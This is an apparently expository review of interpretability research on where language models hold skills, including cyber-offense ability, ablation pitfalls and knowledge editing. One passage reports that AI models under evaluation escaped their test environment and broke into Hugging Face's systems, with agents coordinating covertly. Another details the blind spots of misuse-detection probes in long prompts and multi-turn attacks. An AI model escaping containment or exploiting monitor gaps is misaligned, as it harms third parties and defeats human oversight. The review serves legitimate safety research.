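Another head in the 3B model, L0H23, shows the opposite pattern to L0H14. Removing it lowers the score on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag by 37.6 points and on the code test MBPP by 34.8, but lowers MMLU by only 0.3 and the cybersecurity score by 1.3. Together, the two heads show a double dissociation between kinds of test rather than between subjects.

Bair and colleagues think heads for specific knowledge may emerge only in larger models. A 2.6-point drop in an 8B model is weak evidence for that, and they didn't run WMDP on their larger Qwen models.

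### Recognising vulnerable code

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) studied how Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with 2 billion weights, distinguishes vulnerable code from safe code. They gave it 472 C or C++ functions, half of them vulnerable, from a dataset in which 86% to 92% of the labels are correct.

To find important attention heads, they compared the functions that the model had classified correctly. Each head got the score

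I = (m_vulnerable − m_safe) + 0.5 × (H_safe − H_vulnerable)

Here m is the head's largest attention weight, averaged over functions of one type, and H is the entropy of its attention, which is higher when the head spreads its attention more widely. If a head has m = 0.3 and H = 2.0 on vulnerable functions, and m = 0.6 and H = 1.6 on safe ones, its score is −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5. A negative score means that the head focuses more sharply on safe code.

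The five top-ranked heads all had negative scores, from −0.49 to −0.41. Al Atiiq and colleagues call them "safety detectors" and propose that the model classifies a function as vulnerable when it detects no signs of safe coding, such as a check that data fits in the available memory.

Differences in function length could produce the same pattern. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head tends to spread them more thinly over a longer function. If the vulnerable functions were longer on average, many heads would look like safety detectors. The researchers don't report matching the functions for length.

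They also ranked the MLP neurons in four layers by how much more strongly each fired on vulnerable functions than on safe ones. They then disabled several components and retested the model on functions it had originally classified correctly, so the intact model's score is 100% by design.

| Disabled | Vulnerable functions recognised | Safe functions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
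| Top 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head L0H2 | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |

Disabling only 20 neurons in layer 7 halved the number of correct detections, which is striking, but without a matched control we don't know what disabling 20 other neurons in that layer would have done. The researchers report an ablation result for only one safety detector, L0H2, which ranked fifth, and not for the top-ranked head, L5H2.

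That result doesn't fit their explanation well. If the model calls code vulnerable when it finds no sign of safety, disabling a safety detector should make it call more functions vulnerable. Instead, the model missed 38.5% of the vulnerable functions it had previously recognised and still called almost all the safe ones safe.

A simpler explanation is that the intact model already answered "safe" most of the time. The percentages in the table imply about 83 vulnerable functions and 222 safe ones. If those are all the functions the intact model classified correctly, it had recognised only 35% of the vulnerable functions and 94% of the safe ones. Any damage that made it answer "safe" more often would then look like a loss of vulnerability detection. This can't explain everything, because disabling a whole layer also made the model misjudge over a third of the safe functions.

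Even a perfect map of this skill would cover only part of hacking. Someone who notices a missing check has found a possible flaw, but an attacker must also work out whether the flaw is usable and write a program that uses it reliably. Defenders need to recognise flaws at least as much as attackers do. The task in this study was only to give a one-word verdict on a single function.

*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) comes a little closer to offensive ability, because it looks for where the distinction between safe and vulnerable code arises while a model is writing. But it studies whether ordinary programs turn out secure, and writing an insecure program is different from attacking a system.

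### Exploits: good tests and no map

The strong evidence that models can write exploits all comes from behavioural tests. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) reports that agents built over 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. In the system card for its later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic also judges this skill by results on tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

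Exploit writing would be harder to locate than arithmetic, because it also depends on general coding ability. *PentestEval* (2025) scored exploit writing as a separate stage of a security test. About 69% of the exploits that models wrote were syntactically valid, but there was a clear gap between writing code that runs and writing an exploit that works as intended. An ablation that stopped a model from writing exploits might therefore only have removed its ability to write valid code. Removing the coding region that Kum and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B would presumably have this effect.

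The right control would be a set of ordinary programming tasks of similar length and difficulty. If an ablation harmed performance on exploits much more than on these tasks, that would be evidence of a part specific to attacks. Such a part may not exist. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute has suggested that offensive skill may be emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, removing the offensive skill would also make the model a worse programmer.

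The experiment is at least possible now. Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, can complete long simulated attacks, although less often than the best closed models. Most models researchers have mapped so far are much weaker at this kind of work.

### Detectors of misuse

Companies train probes on their large models' activations to detect whether a user is asking for help with an attack, rather than to locate the model's offensive cyber ability.

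At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to distinguish attack requests from harmless ones. Some of the harmless requests superficially resembled attacks, such as a question about how a famous breach happened. The probes took only the user's prompt as input, so they would give the same score whether the model went on to write an effective attack or a useless one.

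The score can also change when the model's skill does not. The simplest probe missed 13.7% of short attack requests, but 99.1% of attack requests placed in very long prompts full of other code. A better design missed 3.0% of the requests in long prompts, but still missed 26.3% of attacks that became apparent only over several turns of conversation.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Beam, a 501-billion-weight model from Reflection AI. They divided long records of agents at work into chunks, and a language model labelled each chunk harmful or harmless according to a written policy. They set the probe's alarm thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used Kimi K3 to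 read the text.

The probe's lead is smaller than it looks because the probe also flagged more of the harmless chunks (10.8%, against 7.2% for Kimi K3) and had learned from about a million labelled examples, whereas Kimi K3 had only a prompt. The two were nearly equal at detecting whether a session contained any harm (94.1% and 92.6%).

But even a perfect detector of this kind wouldn't measure skill, because its labels depend on purpose. Under the policy, scanning a network is harmful only if the purpose is malicious. Two sessions that require the same skill can therefore have opposite labels, and the probe is trained to tell the purposes apart. It should flag a clumsy attempt at theft but not an expert test that the owner has authorised.

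Alfano and colleagues also ran text from other models through Beam to obtain some of the activations. The probe can therefore flag an attack that Beam only read and might not have been able to carry out. To measure skill, researchers would need to train a probe on whether an attempt succeeds instead, with the purpose held constant.

Anthropic uses different methods to measure a model's cyber skill and to monitor how that skill is used. *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the cyber section of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the company measured the model's skill with benchmarks and practical tests, and that it uses probes to monitor three categories of use.

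### Skill measured in hours

Lyptus Research, a non-profit group in Australia, measures offensive skill entirely from behaviour. It borrowed its method from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, record which tasks a model completes, and fit a curve to the results. A simple curve of this type is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

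where t is the expert's time and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. With h = 3 hours and k = 1, a model would complete 75% of one-hour tasks and 25% of nine-hour tasks.

In a first version from June 2025, the best models had a horizon of six minutes (Peters 2025, *extending cyber task horizons*). Peters, who later founded Lyptus, listed that version's weaknesses in a Manifund funding proposal, *Measuring attack selection as an emergent capability*. Each model had only one attempt at each task, the estimates of human time relied heavily on AI, and all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions.

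The next version, which drew on ten security professionals, put the time horizon of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Both models date from early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

The three-hour horizon was measured with a limit of two million tokens per task, and UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, found that larger budgets raise the measured horizon. In its tests on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% with the same weights, and there was no sign of levelling off. Two evaluators could therefore publish very different horizons for the same model.

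Still, unlike the probes, a horizon measures whether the model succeeds and on how difficult a task. It doesn't identify which parts of the model are responsible. Nobody has yet shown that internal evidence improves a forecast of a model's offensive performance once its horizon is known.

### Whether a map could contain a long operation

Some researchers would say that a map of the model is the wrong place to look for the ability to run an operation, because that ability also depends on things outside the weights. The model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, stores its notes and selects its next input. Several agents may also share the work.

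*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that offensive capability belongs to the whole system. The paper's set-up found all nine of its targets when experts assisted it and none when it ran autonomously. By the paper's own account, the assisted version took months to design and required specialist knowledge.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a similar jump. People with no security expertise can now use agents to solve hacking challenges that were very difficult for novices using chatbots from August 2025. The models also improved over the same period, so the tools can't account for all of the improvement.

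The clearest real case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into its systems. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that agents coordinated through shared infrastructure in the weeks before the attack and again during it. A map of one model's attention heads and neurons would not show the messages those agents exchanged or the files they left for each other.

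But the model also matters a great deal, so better harnesses do not explain all of the gains. UK AISI tested several generations of models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. With the same budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 leading American models reached step 28.5 on average and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten, while Kimi K3 reached step 17 and finished once in ten.

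A map could locate what the model contributes under a particular harness. Researchers would keep the tools, memory and token budget fixed, disable a component, and count the steps that the model still completes. If several agents run on the same weights, researchers would disable the component in every agent. The result might not apply to another harness, which could rely on different parts of the model. For example, if a harness keeps good notes, the model might not need some of its own machinery for tracking earlier events.

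Such an experiment would need strict controls, because long tasks magnify small amounts of damage. If each of 32 steps succeeds independently with probability p, the model completes them all with probability p³². A success rate of 98.7% per step gives 66% for the whole operation, and 93.1% gives only 10%. Real agents can retry failed steps, so their overall success rate falls less steeply. Even so, an ablation that made a model slightly worse at everything could look as though it had removed the ability to run an operation. Researchers would have to check that the ablated model could still finish an equally long task unrelated to security, such as a large programming project.

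## Maps drawn without categories chosen in advance

A map that starts from chosen tasks can find only the parts of a model that matter for those tasks. Han and colleagues used 46 tasks in four domains, so their map could not have shown which neurons a model uses to close brackets, for example, though it needs to close them in code, algebra and ordinary prose.

Researchers can instead run a model on a large and varied set of texts, group the components that tend to be active together, and only then try to find out what each group does. This can reveal functions that nobody thought to test. But the groups are harder to test. When researchers start from a task with right answers, they know what to measure after disabling a component, whereas here they first have to work out what the group might do. Components can also be active together without doing the same job, as neurons for indentation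 and for semicolons would be on code. Researchers also still have to choose the texts and the number of groups.

### Sorting neurons and texts together

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons and inputs at the same time. They ran three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on varied instructions and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each instruction. They put the responses on a common scale so that neurons that are usually active wouldn't dominate. They then sorted every neuron and input into exactly one of K modules, each containing some neurons and the inputs that activate them most.

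The best sorting is the one with the highest value of

L = ξ × B, where B = K / Σ_k 1/(n_k s_k)

Here ξ is the average activation over all pairs of a neuron and an input in the same module, and module k has n_k neurons and s_k inputs. Maximising ξ alone could produce one huge module and many tiny ones, so B is higher when the modules are closer in size. Take four neurons, four inputs and two modules. If each module has two neurons and two inputs, B = 2/(1/4 + 1/4) = 4. If one has three of each and the other has one of each, B = 2/(1/9 + 1) = 1.8, and ξ would have to be 2.2 times as high to offset the lower B. This favours modules of similar size, although a model might well use far more neurons for some functions than for others.

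There are too many possible sortings to try them all, so the algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L, does the same for each input, and repeats until nothing moves. No single move can improve the final sorting, but a better one may exist.

The researchers named each module by having a language model summarise the inputs that activated it most. In the 3-billion-weight model, a map with ten modules included "Algorithmic Programming" and "Writing". A map with 20 had separate modules for debugging and system programming, and for creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues see this as a hierarchy, but similar names are weak evidence of that. A better test would check whether the smaller modules contain the same neurons as the larger one.

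Their method reached a higher L than five other clustering methods, as expected, because the others don't try to maximise L. A more useful test used the average activation of each module to predict an input's category, such as mathematics or translation. With five modules in the largest model, a simple classifier was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the best alternative clustering. With 20 modules, the figures were 81.8% and 79.9%. So the best alternative did nearly as well, except when there were very few modules. A random grouping of neurons would also have been a useful comparison, since its averages might predict the category fairly well too.

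The method cannot fully support the word "decoupled" in the title. The algorithm has to put each neuron in only one module, so it would produce separate modules even if most neurons had several functions. Yu and colleagues call this a simplification that picks out each neuron's main function. Their main experiments also measure only activity, not effects on the answer.

### Skills spread across communities

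Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, another chat model. Their "modules" are whole weight matrices, each with millions of weights. They chose 53 skills from cognitive science in advance, but used an algorithm to determine how the skills and matrices group together.

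One study used 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and GPT-3.5's lists of the skills that each question requires. For each set, the researchers pruned the weights that mattered least and measured how much of each weight matrix survived. A matrix has a strong link to planning, for example, if much of it survives when the questions require planning. An algorithm then formed communities of skills that depend on similar matrices and communities of matrices that serve similar skills.

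The groups of skills matched standard cognitive categories, such as language and social cognition, about as well as random groups would. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.78 for Han and colleagues' tasks. Each community of matrices had its own mix of skills, but the communities were closely connected. The researchers measured this with the participation coefficient:

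P = 1 − Σ_c (share of a matrix's links that go to community c)²

P is 0 if all of a matrix's links go to one community and 0.75 if they are spread evenly over four. For most matrices, P was between 0.6 and 1.0.

Bhandari and colleagues then used the map to choose which matrices to train. When they trained only the matrices in the community that best matched a dataset's skills, accuracy was no better than when they trained randomly chosen matrices. Training all the matrices worked best. They therefore advise against tuning single modules and recommend methods that use the whole network.

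The advice is reasonable for raising accuracy, but it is weak evidence that skills have no location. Training all the matrices also gives the model many more weights to adjust. The random matrices were of the same types as the ones they replaced and came from only one or two layers away, so they might have learned the task equally well anyway. Training fewer parts can do less harm to other abilities, as it did in Yin and colleagues' experiment with programming languages.

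The labels are another problem. The 53 skills include echoic memory, or memory for sounds, which no written question tests. And if GPT-3.5 often lists two skills together, they will seem to use the same matrices, whatever happens inside the model.

The size of the units probably explains much of the disagreement between Bhandari and colleagues' results and maps that show clearer separation, because two unrelated groups of neurons in the same matrix would look like one shared part. Their results are therefore compatible with a model with some specialised neurons scattered among many shared ones, as Han and colleagues' map suggests.

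### Small groups that pass ablation tests

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and disabled them. They ran the model on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient to estimate its effect on the next token, and kept the top five neurons in each layer. This avoids grouping neurons that are active but have no effect.

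The researchers linked two neurons if both made the top five on the same prompts much more often than chance would predict. If each makes the top five on 1% of prompts, both would do so by chance on about 1,000 of ten million prompts, and the researchers would link them only if the count reached about 1,250. An algorithm then searched for tightly linked groups at six levels of detail.

They tested the groups on another ten million prompts, using KL divergence to measure how much an ablation changes the model's predictions. It is zero if nothing changes. A group explains part of a prediction if it passes three tests in the same set of layers:

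- Removing the group changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Removing nearly all MLP neurons in those layers also changes it substantially.
- Keeping only the group, plus a few neurons that matter on a large share of prompts, leaves it almost the same (at most 0.2).

So the group is both necessary and sufficient, but only within those layers, because the rest of the network is still working.

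In one example, six neurons across six layers favour, after "an", words that start with a vowel. Removing them gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed little. Keeping only these six and four of the generally important neurons, out of 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, gave a divergence of just 0.053. The six are largely interchangeable. With the rest of those layers disabled, removing any one of them made almost no difference, so ablating one neuron at a time could easily have missed the group.

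Other groups close brackets, complete formatting commands or make the word "fraction" less likely. One group of 42 neurons supports multiplication in ordinary products, prime factorisations and unit conversions. Researchers would find it hard to think of all these functions in advance, and a benchmark would test few of them.

Groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. A language model sorted the groups into eight types that the researchers had defined, placing 42.3% under common phrases and only 3.7% under retrieval and computation. The search therefore found many groups for narrow language patterns, but none for anything as broad as coding or social reasoning.

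That doesn't rule out broad modules. Han and colleagues' lists had over 1,300 neurons for each task, about ten times the limit in Shilov and colleagues' search. Shilov and colleagues also looked only at the last position in each prompt, and at each level of detail a neuron could belong to only one group. The groups depended on the choice of texts and the level of detail, and they warn that a function the search missed may still have its own small set of neurons.

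### NeuroCogMap's 270 parcels

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) set out to map broad abilities. They worked mainly with Gemma2-2B and repeated some tests on Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that respond to the same sentences into "parcels", a term from brain mapping.

This map only partly avoids preset categories. To choose the inputs, the researchers collected 5,683 papers on language models and extracted 45 capabilities, along with the benchmarks used to test them. An ability that has no benchmark could therefore be missing from the map. The researchers also discarded about half of the active features because these responded too broadly, which makes the model look more specialised than it is.

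They tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 300 parcels and chose the number with the highest score:

C = 0.4 × cluster quality + 0.3 × description quality + 0.3 × (1 − redundancy)

Cluster quality measures how compact the parcels are compared with parcels from unstructured data. A language model judges description quality and redundancy from the written descriptions, so 60% of the score depends on how well the parcels can be put into words. The best-scoring number of parcels was 270 for both Gemma models and 240 for Llama. These numbers are convenient levels of detail, and there is no reason to think that Gemma2-2B has exactly 270 natural parts.

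The parcels were fairly stable when the researchers compressed the data more or less heavily or ran the algorithm for longer. Across 16 versions, the average overlap between matching parcels (the number of features in both, divided by the number in either) was 0.79, and the lowest average for any two versions was 0.64. The researchers didn't vary the texts or the number of parcels in this test.

Sun and colleagues then linked parcels to capabilities. Half of a link's strength comes from the similarity between the written descriptions of the parcel and the capability. The other half combines how active the parcel is on the relevant benchmarks with how much strengthening or suppressing it changes the probability of the right answer. Suppressing strongly linked parcels lowered this probability more than suppressing unrelated ones. That supports the links, but the test is partly circular because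 the links were partly based on the same kind of effect.

In another test, the researchers strengthened one parcel at a time while the model answered questions, and reported that the answers moved closer in meaning to the parcel's description. But they counted only the best result from several strengths and left out answers that hadn't changed. The highest of several noisy scores often shows an improvement even when there is no real effect.

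### Signatures of failure

Sun and colleagues also compared the parcels' activity in good and bad answers. They studied hallucination (false or unsupported claims), social bias, refusal failure (complying with a harmful request) and sycophancy (giving way to the user's opinion). For each dataset, they trained a classifier on the differences and tested it on other answers from the same dataset. The table shows average AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen bad answer higher than a randomly chosen good one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

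| Failure | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Social bias | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Refusal failure | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Sycophancy | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Some of the detectors compared with NeuroCogMap used only the model's outputs. SelfCheckGPT, for example, samples several answers to the same question and checks them for contradictions. On plain factual questions in Llama, it scored 0.673 and NeuroCogMap scored 0.691. The gap was much wider on questions that invite common misconceptions, where SelfCheckGPT scored 0.496 and NeuroCogMap 0.663, perhaps because a model can repeat a misconception consistently. For sycophancy on factual questions in Gemma2-2B, a similar consistency check scored 0.651 and NeuroCogMap 0.685.

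NeuroCogMap needs the finished answer, but none of the methods it was compared with simply read that answer and judged it. This omission matters most for the near-perfect scores. Anyone can tell a refusal from harmful instructions by reading it. In the bias test, a fair answer often says there isn't enough information, while a biased one picks a social group, so the activations would differ just because the words do. An ordinary probe on Gemma2-2B's activations scored 0.999 for bias, which left almost no room for the parcels to improve the score.

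The signatures are also hard to interpret. In Gemma2-2B, a parcel labelled "Country Identification" was more active in false answers to the misconception questions but more active in true answers to the plain factual ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that hallucination has more than one internal cause. The pattern could instead reflect differences in how often the true and false answers in the two datasets mention countries. Training the classifier on one dataset and testing it on the other would help separate these explanations.

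Changing the parcels' activity raised Gemma2-2B's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%, but reduced sycophancy in the Gemma models by only about two percentage points. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the refusal test, so that increase is hard to judge without the refusal rate for harmless requests.

### Whether the labels predict new inputs

If a label is right, it should help predict which new inputs will activate the module. Sun and colleagues tested this by having a language model read the parcels' descriptions and estimate how active they would be on new examples. The correlation between estimated and actual activity was 0.21 in Gemma2-9B-IT and 0.27 in Llama. The best of the alternatives, which included random groupings and keyword lists, reached 0.15 and 0.17. The descriptions therefore contain some information, but even a correlation of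 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The test's design may partly explain the low correlations, since the language model considered only the ten parcels whose descriptions were closest in meaning to each example.

Tigges and colleagues' descriptions of single neurons did much better, but their main test was easier. Labels for larger groups may also be less reliable because they come from the inputs that activate a group most, which may not be typical. A module whose top inputs are all Python functions might get the label "programming" when it responds to indentation. One could check by testing it on indented poems and on code without indentation.

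Shilov and colleagues' "an" group has the best-tested label. The group passed the ablation tests on 20,339 new prompts, and 99.7% of those prompts ended in "an". When the researchers instead started with 8,000 prompts that ended in "an" and removed six of the group's neurons, most of the predictions changed. The exceptions included fixed expressions such as "to give you an example", where the model can probably predict the next word without these neurons.

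Both checks are much harder to run on a label such as "Writing" or "Algorithmic Programming", because someone first has to decide which texts belong under it. Shilov and colleagues say that many of their groups have unclear boundaries, and that the labels a language model gave them may be wrong or too broad.

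## Two cases in which locating a function misled

An ablation can show that a system fails at a task without a certain part, but working out what the part does requires further inference. Two well-known studies show how that inference can go wrong, one on a computer chip that engineers understand completely and the other on a language model's knowledge of simple facts.

### Transistors that only one game needed

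In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early Apple and Commodore computers. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

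They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay switched on. If the chip then failed to draw a game's first frame, they counted the transistor as necessary for that game. They found 1,560 transistors necessary for all three games, 200 for two games, and 186 for only one. Disabling any one of the remaining 1,564 (the paper says 1,565) had no effect.

Jonas and Kording describe it as grossly misleading to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors form simple circuits, such as one that adds binary digits, and the program that the chip reads from memory determines which game runs. If Donkey Kong were the only one of the games tested to use a certain instruction before its first frame, disabling the transistors for that instruction would stop only Donkey Kong, though any other game that used the instruction would need them too. The test also covered only the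 start of each game, so a transistor that matters once play begins would have looked useless.

The chip's designers built it to run any program, whereas training puts a language model's abilities into the same weights that researchers disable. A model could therefore have parts specialised for arithmetic even though the chip has none for Pitfall. But in a model, as in the chip, breaking a task by removing a part does not show that the part performs the task. Jonas and Kording suggest making the chip repeat a single operation, so that researchers could link a failure to that operation. Minimal pairs serve a similar purpose in language models because the two problems differ in only one way.

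### A necessary signal with no content

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar case in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model asked to pick a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the preference by 24% on ten new questions, so they looked like neurons for knowledge of capitals.

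Yavuz then gave each neuron the value it had on a different capital question. If the neurons carried information about Paris, values from a question about Stockholm should have disrupted the answers, but the answers barely changed. The neurons' values were nearly the same on every question, typically about 2.5 in size and varying by about 0.12. The model needs this steady signal to answer, but the signal doesn't indicate which capital is right. The signal might help with the two-option format, for instance.

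Maps based on attribution patching are less prone to this error, because neurons with steady values score close to zero. The error is more likely when researchers only set components to zero.

### Finding a fact and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that the place to change a fact is where a map shows the model stores it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers.

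They located the facts by causal tracing. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers, leave everything else noisy, and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

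tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.54. A large effect means those layers carry information about the fact.

Hase and colleagues changed facts with ROME, a method that makes a rank-1 change to a weight matrix in one MLP. Its developers had chosen layer 6 of GPT-J from average tracing results. Hase and colleagues tried nine layers for each fact and measured how close each edit brought the probability of a new, false answer to 1.

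At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, so facts that traced strongly to that layer were no easier to change there, contrary to what one would expect. In most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME worked at nearly every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. Across all combinations of method and edit, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most with an artificial kind of edit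 that used the same noisy input as tracing.

Tracing may still have found the right layers despite these results. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model carries in others, because each layer adds to the residual stream. If so, the best layer to edit need not be one that carries the fact.

### Later work on editing

Causal tracing can locate the same fact in different layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt, which makes it hard to choose one layer to edit.

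However, tracing does predict the best layers to edit in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing across layers in two models that write by filling in masked words. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers.

Other researchers have used tracing with some success. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0 on a fine-grained test of whether the change generalised, while edits to the last three layers scored 70.9. Choosing layers separately for each input raised the score to 76.3. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports that located layers were important for making a model selectively forget particular people, but it combined tracing with other tests, including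 transplanting weights. So tracing can suggest a reasonable range of layers in some models, but researchers still have to try the edits.

The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a function's location, is also weak. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple correction to these heads' outputs made the model more truthful, while doing the same to random heads often had no noticeable effect.

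The random control seemed to show that the 16 heads are special only because the original edit was so crude. When Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set, random heads often did as well as the located ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. They then tried 24 single heads chosen at random, and five of these were each enough on their own.

### When removing a part changes nothing

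A part can also play a role even if the model does just as well without it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output, yet disabling all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

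These backups are hard to find by removing one head at a time. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much harm removing each one did, and the ranking barely distinguished the eight known backups from other heads (an AUROC of 0.60). When they removed the three main heads first, their search for backups reached an AUROC of 0.94.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that such compensation also occurs on ordinary text, in several model families. They measured a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair.

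Some of this repair happens because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before calculating the logits. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the head supplies 0.5 of it. If rescaling increases what is left by 2%, the new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect.

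Later neurons can also reduce the measured effect of removing a head, because some of them partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and this causes later neurons to subtract 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons that do this vary from prompt to prompt.

In this last case, the small ablation effect is arguably accurate, since the head's net contribution was only 0.3 to begin with. A true backup, by contrast, contributes more once the main component is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much apparent self-repair comes from opposing heads that are already active in the intact model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both effects in GPT-2 XL. Removing ten heads that retrieve information led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker opposition and 0.51 from other components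 contributing more.

Self-repair can be large. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled whole attention layers in a model with 7 billion weights. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. The model was trained without randomly switching off parts of the network, which developers sometimes do to make a network robust.

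Other parts of the model usually compensate only partly for a removed part, so removing a very important one still tends to do visible harm. Researchers are most likely to overlook moderately important parts, because the harm from removing them can fall below the researchers' threshold. To address this, researchers can remove suspected backups together, since no control group of random components can reveal them.

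### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if one circuit can do a task alone, other circuits in the network may be able to do it too. The question of whether only one explanation fits the evidence is called identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

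The number of explanations grew with network size but fell when a network learned several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks. Language models are much larger and learn far more tasks, so it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits for the Mary and John task in GPT-2. They trained a search to find a circuit that does the task on its own, then penalised the search for reusing that circuit's connections. This gave two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both always scored the right name higher, yet they shared only 96 connections.

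Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the task and that no component is indispensable. The first claim may be too strong, since a search trained to find a working circuit might assemble one that the intact model doesn't normally use. The two circuits also aren't independent. When the researchers removed the first, the rest of the network still contained over 90% of the second but chose the right name only 46% of the time, which is about chance.

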